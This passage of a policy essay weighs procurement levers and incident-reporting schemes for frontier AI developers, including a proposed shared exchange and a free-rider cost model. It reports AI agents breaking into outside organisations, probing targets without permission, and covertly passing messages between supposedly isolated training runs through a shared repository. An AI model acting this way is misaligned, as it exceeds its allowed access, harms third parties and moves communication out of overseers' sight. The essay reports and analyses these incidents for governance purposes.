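Even where the threat to withhold testing works, a government would be reckless to carry it out. The British institute still tested GPT-6 Astra in the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Refusing to test it would have punished OpenAI by leaving the public with less information about the company's most powerful model.

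A government can penalize a developer that doesn't comply, without losing information about its models, by separating the test from the benefits that come with it. It could make the test compulsory and keep testing every developer, but withdraw the noncompliant developer's permission to advertise a good result or its priority for an early appointment. It could also stop buying that developer's products.

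### Government contracts as a stronger lever

An essay on the UK's planned AI legislation compares possible rewards and penalties by how practical they are and how much they would affect companies. It rates access to British resources, such as cloud services, data centres and the UK Biobank's health data, as a weak incentive because they probably aren't worth much to AI companies. It rates public procurement highly on both measures. Contracts can involve large sums, and British procurement law already allows the government to consider a company's record. The government could favour companies that do more than the law requires and bar those that break it.

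These ratings are one person's judgement, each supported by a sentence or two of reasoning. The essay treats testing by the UK institute as a possible legal duty, not as a reward, so it doesn't directly rate access to testing. Its reasoning about resources still applies, since a developer with enough alternatives to a resource won't change its conduct to keep it.

Procurement also fits the compliance condition better than testing does. A government can withhold contracts from developers that don't comply, no private supplier can replace a government contract, and the government can still examine a developer's models after ending its contract. If a developer stood to lose contracts worth $500 million in profit, the threat would deter breaches worth up to $220 million, about 20 times as much as the threat of losing the tests in the example.

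In March 2026, the American government's CAISI formed a partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). TechTarget questions whether the 30-day review will really be voluntary for companies that want federal contracts. An unwritten condition like this might work, but developers can't be sure how to satisfy it.

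A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how procurement can go wrong. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and the administration planned to phase out government use of its products over six months. Anthropic did not give way. By May two lawsuits were pending, and a federal judge had called the designation "Orwellian". A developer with enough private customers can evidently withstand even a severe threat from a government buyer, and here the government was using the threat to weaken a safeguard. A law that tied contracts only to compliance with specified safety duties would make it harder to use procurement this way.

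## Shared AI incident reporting: what developers would gain and risk

An incident report is a notice to an authority or shared body that an AI system caused serious harm, nearly caused it, or escaped control. The European Union and California already require frontier developers to report their most serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. These reports go to governments, and the laws do little to pass the lessons on to other developers. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a shared system that would pass them on, but most leading developers do not belong to the group.

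### What developers must report, and what they get for it

| | European Union | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | Similar to California's |
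| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

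The Code requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other harm within 15.

Developers get some confidentiality. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. EU officials must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents with the names removed, which developers can read whether or not they have reported anything. None of the three laws offers a safe harbour for the failure being reported.

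The thresholds also miss many incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that California officials did not think the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models met the state's threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the attack began in a test. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

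### What a shared system could give back

The most obvious benefit is early warning. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. In one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be isolated. Any other developer with a similar repository could check its own logs for the same behavior, which it might not otherwise have thought to do.

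Warnings are less useful the later they arrive. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* shows that OpenAI had discovered at least three of the incidents on 25 May, more than three months before it published them. The company has since promised to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially ones that involve other companies, can take longer.

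A shared body could also compare incidents across developers. One company that finds an agent using a stray password may blame a careless engineer, but five similar reports would point to a common weakness in how agents handle passwords. The body could then write a test for that weakness and help members fix it. Small developers would benefit most from this technical help, but even the largest would gain something because they can't see inside their rivals' systems.

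Finally, the system could protect the report, for example by barring its use in court or reducing the penalty for what it reveals. A private body can promise confidentiality, but only a legislature can reliably stop a court or regulator from demanding the report.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Six leading developers already exchange some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three things:

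- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards);
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. For instance, a member could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own safeguards, but not to improve its sales. The Forum also built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

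Developers outside the Forum don't receive this information, so the benefit is excludable. Meta takes part although it refused to sign the EU's Code, perhaps because the Forum's members set its terms. xAI is not listed as a participant. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete safety improvements in the first year, but it gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't judge how much members share or whether they hold back their worst failures.

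The Forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to an authority after a specific event. It warns that developers will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Suppose a developer tells the Forum on Monday that one of its agents has probably escaped control. If New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, Monday's message could later prove that a report on Friday was late. The developer's lawyers might prefer to send no message until they finish investigating.

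The Forum's members would benefit from narrow reporting duties, but their argument about voluntary sharing is still reasonable. A legislature could protect the message without weakening the reporting duty if it barred regulators from using the message as evidence but let them penalise late reports they can prove with other evidence.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition, in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack became public. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's aviation reporting system as an example to learn from.

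Members would report certain near misses, as well as cases where an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule aimed at the summer's incidents: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer would therefore have to report its agent's attack on a real company even if the agent believed it was a simulation.

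The deadlines are as follows:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes preliminary facts, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| Within 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

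These come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. A member would be volunteering for stricter duties than the law imposes, because SAFE's deadline for the first report is shorter than California's 15 days and its triggers are broader than those of any of the three laws.

Members would also preserve detailed records, including the instructions an agent received, every tool it used, its permissions and any human approvals. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. Without such records, investigators would have to rely on what the developer's staff remembered or chose to tell them.

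The alliance would receive the reports, analyse them and notify the parties concerned, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The draft promises neutral governance, with no single company in control, and lists the removal of identities as a principle. But TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned commentary, points out that there was not yet a system for removing them. Even with names removed, other members could often guess the source from the technical details if only a handful of developers train frontier models. An anonymous report from one of the country's many pilots is much harder to trace.

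In early September the alliance was still asking for comments on the draft, so SAFE has no record to judge.

### No independent recipient and no legal protection

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which receives incident reports from pilots. He once entered restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he reported it because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the result. Companies would run SAFE, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". A developer would be sending evidence of its failures to a body that includes its customers, suppliers and possibly its competitors.

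The promise of neutrality has become harder to believe since Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. Once the sale closes, two of the five companies named as drafters will have the same owner, and that owner sells chips to most of the developers SAFE hopes to attract.

Legal protection is a more serious gap. According to TinyFish, the draft says that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights. The records a member keeps for others to learn from could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against it. If a SAFE member's agent broke into a supplier's network and copied customer data, the member would have to keep the agent's full record and describe the failure within four business days. That would make the member easier to sue than a developer outside SAFE, which might have deleted some of the records in the ordinary course of business and written nothing down.

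The alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity already has a culture of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". However, a SAFE report would describe the member's own failure. The American government's threat feed lost most of its participants even though they had legal protection and were asked for much less embarrassing information.

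Membership figures also don't show whether rivals would share information. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, cited the number of participants in response to doubts about this. More than 100 companies had joined by October, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. Without those four, SAFE would learn much more about companies that use AI agents than about the models most likely to fail in new ways.

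These developers have other places to share information. OpenAI runs its own consortium for exchanging cybersecurity information, called Defense Factory, with support from Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*. To attract them, SAFE therefore has to be better than both the Forum and Defense Factory.

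Lawmakers might supply the missing protection by granting AI companies immunity, but Justin Philip Flores, who commented on Accascina's article, thought voters would be hard to persuade after the summer's disclosures. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft's mistake without a report from its pilot, whereas nobody outside an AI company can see most of what its agents do. Accascina conceded the point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. That record would benefit the public, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to contribute.

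### What SAFE would have changed in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test because its dates are known. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) puts the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On Monday 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. The first, confidential report under SAFE would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after OpenAI's public disclosure.

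The longer delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone. A duty to report can't help with an incident the developer hasn't noticed. Hugging Face could have sent the technical traces of the attack to every member of an exchange and asked them to search their logs, which might have identified OpenAI a few days sooner. GovAI recommends better ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which would shorten this delay more than a tighter reporting deadline would.

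A warning seems to have mattered more at Anthropic. The breaches it disclosed on 30 July happened in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Flores says Anthropic had not been looking at its logs until OpenAI disclosed its own failure. If he is right, that disclosure led Anthropic to find its breaches within ten days, after some of the evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months.

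This case strongly supports sharing incidents but only weakly supports limiting that sharing to members, since Anthropic learned of the problem from a public announcement without having to join or report anything first. An exchange would help most with less dramatic incidents, which a developer could keep to itself.

### Why each developer might wait for the others

Warnings prevent the most harm when every developer receives them. But if they go to everyone, a developer can free ride, benefiting from its rivals' reports without filing any of its own. To use the warnings as an inducement to report, the system would have to withhold them from developers that don't.

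In an example with invented figures, six developers of equal size are deciding whether to report incidents. Reporting costs each of them $5 million a year, of which $3 million is extra legal risk and $2 million is staff time. Each developer's reports are worth $2 million a year to every other developer that sees them, $0.5 million from urgent warnings and $1.5 million from detailed analysis. A developer learns nothing new from its own reports.

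The table shows how much a developer gains or loses by joining instead of staying out, in millions of dollars a year.

| Others already reporting | Only members receive anything | Everyone gets warnings, members get analysis | Everyone receives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | −3 | −3.5 | −5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 4 | +3 | +1 | −5 |
| 5 | +5 | +2.5 | −5 |

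If only members receive anything, the first three developers to join lose money until a fourth joins. Suppose one developer joins at the start of each year. The first loses $5 million in the first year, $3 million in the second and $1 million in the third. It begins to gain in the fourth year and breaks even at the end of the sixth. The sixth developer gains $5 million in its first year. Every developer would therefore prefer to wait for the others to join, so perhaps none will start.

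If developers receive every report whether or not they contribute, it never pays to join. Each of the six would still be $5 million better off if all of them reported than if none did. But any one of them could stop reporting, save $5 million and keep reading the other five's reports. If they all reason this way, none of them will report.

The example treats the developers as equals, which probably overstates how attractive a closed exchange is to the leaders. The most advanced developer tends to encounter new kinds of failure first, so it has the most to report and the least to learn from the others. It might refuse to join even when all its rivals are members.

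### Urgent warnings for everyone, detailed analysis for contributors

The table's middle column shows a compromise called tiered access. Every developer would get urgent warnings, such as "agents are using this kind of repository to communicate between isolated tests, so check yours". Only developers that report incidents would also get the full technical analysis, the tests for finding the flaw and help fixing it.

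This makes it harder to get started, because a developer gains only once four others have joined, instead of three, but nobody misses a warning that could prevent an attack. A law that protected reports could offset this difficulty. If it removed the $3 million of legal risk, reporting would cost $2 million, and the tiered system would be worth joining once two others had joined. A developer would still lose money by joining an exchange that gave everything to everyone, but only $2 million.

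Accascina would give outsiders more by keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons, with narrow and temporary exceptions. He argues that if the lessons stay inside a closed group, outsiders will keep making the same mistakes, and eventually those mistakes will hurt the members too. For example, an outsider's agent can attack a member's network. This is a good argument for publishing any lesson that helps a developer contain its agents, but a weaker one for publishing analysis that mainly saves staff time, such as a ready-made test for a flaw that the public warning has already described.

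A detailed account of a jailbreak that still works would help attackers as well as developers, so the exchange would have to describe the danger without giving instructions until developers had fixed the flaw. The developer that reported it should be able to object to publication but, as Accascina says, shouldn't be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

Tiered access also has a weakness that no division of benefits can fix. A developer could report a few trivial incidents, hide a serious one and still receive all the analysis. In the earlier model, the value of the service would again cancel out of the compliance condition. The exchange could require members to let an outside evaluator compare their reports with the records their agents leave, and suspend access to the analysis for any that had concealed something. But developers would give up much more in such an inspection than in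 a report, and some would leave.

### Making the reports compulsory

A mandate removes the problem of who joins first. In the example, a penalty of more than $5 million a year would bring in all six developers if it were likely enough to be imposed, even if everyone received every report. A $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation, would be too small even if the developer were certain to pay it. A legislature could raise the penalty, lower the cost of reporting, or do both.

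GovAI's brief recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover the events of July. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases, specifying which records developers must keep, and making developers plan and complete repairs. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests testing safe harbours in pilot schemes. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection a frontier developer would want, or whether it would use a safe harbour to excuse failures it could have prevented.

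The protection could be narrow. For example, a developer that reported an incident within 72 hours and repaired the fault might avoid the fine for that breach, unless it left out important facts. Victims would keep their right to sue. This would give the developer a benefit that rivals who didn't report wouldn't get, without requiring the exchange to hide warnings from anyone.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (Ortega, 2025) relies on legal duties instead of rewards. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to make a documented case that the model does not threaten national security. After release, it would have to report incidents to a government agency, which would help change the developer's security procedures. Officials could use classified information to connect an incident at one company with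 a foreign attack elsewhere, which a private exchange could not do. But a developer might hesitate to report a borderline case to an agency that could then demand security changes.

Adverse-event reporting is broader and comes from medicine. Drug companies must report serious side effects to the regulator, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily, so the regulator doesn't depend on the company alone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on experience from medicine and other industries, and cites work by Gailmard, Spence and Ho on how oversight after release can uncover unanticipated risks. Companies are motivated by the duty to report and the penalty for failing to, but outsiders have no such duty, so they need a simple way to report and confidence that doing so won't get them into trouble.

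*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes independent researchers who find a flaw and keep quiet, partly because they have no legal protection. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw affects several. The paper proposes legal terms that protect good-faith research, payments for finding flaws, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected developer. Developers would then receive warnings about their own products that they had not paid to discover. Concealing a failure would also become riskier, since someone else might already have reported it to the centre.

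However, outsiders can't report what happens inside a company's network. Few of the incidents that OpenAI published in September would have been visible to a customer or outside researcher. To learn about the rest, an authority still needs the developer's report, an employee who speaks up, or an inspector with access to the records.

Governments have begun to discuss sharing incident reports across borders. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, again citing aviation, proposed an international pilot that would cover serious failures and near misses. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he made the proposal at a meeting about a joint call for control of frontier AI, which representatives of 21 countries signed and nine more countries later joined. The signatories include Germany, Canada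 and Australia, but not the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. The pilot would therefore depend on what developers chose to share or on what participating governments could require of companies that sell in their countries.
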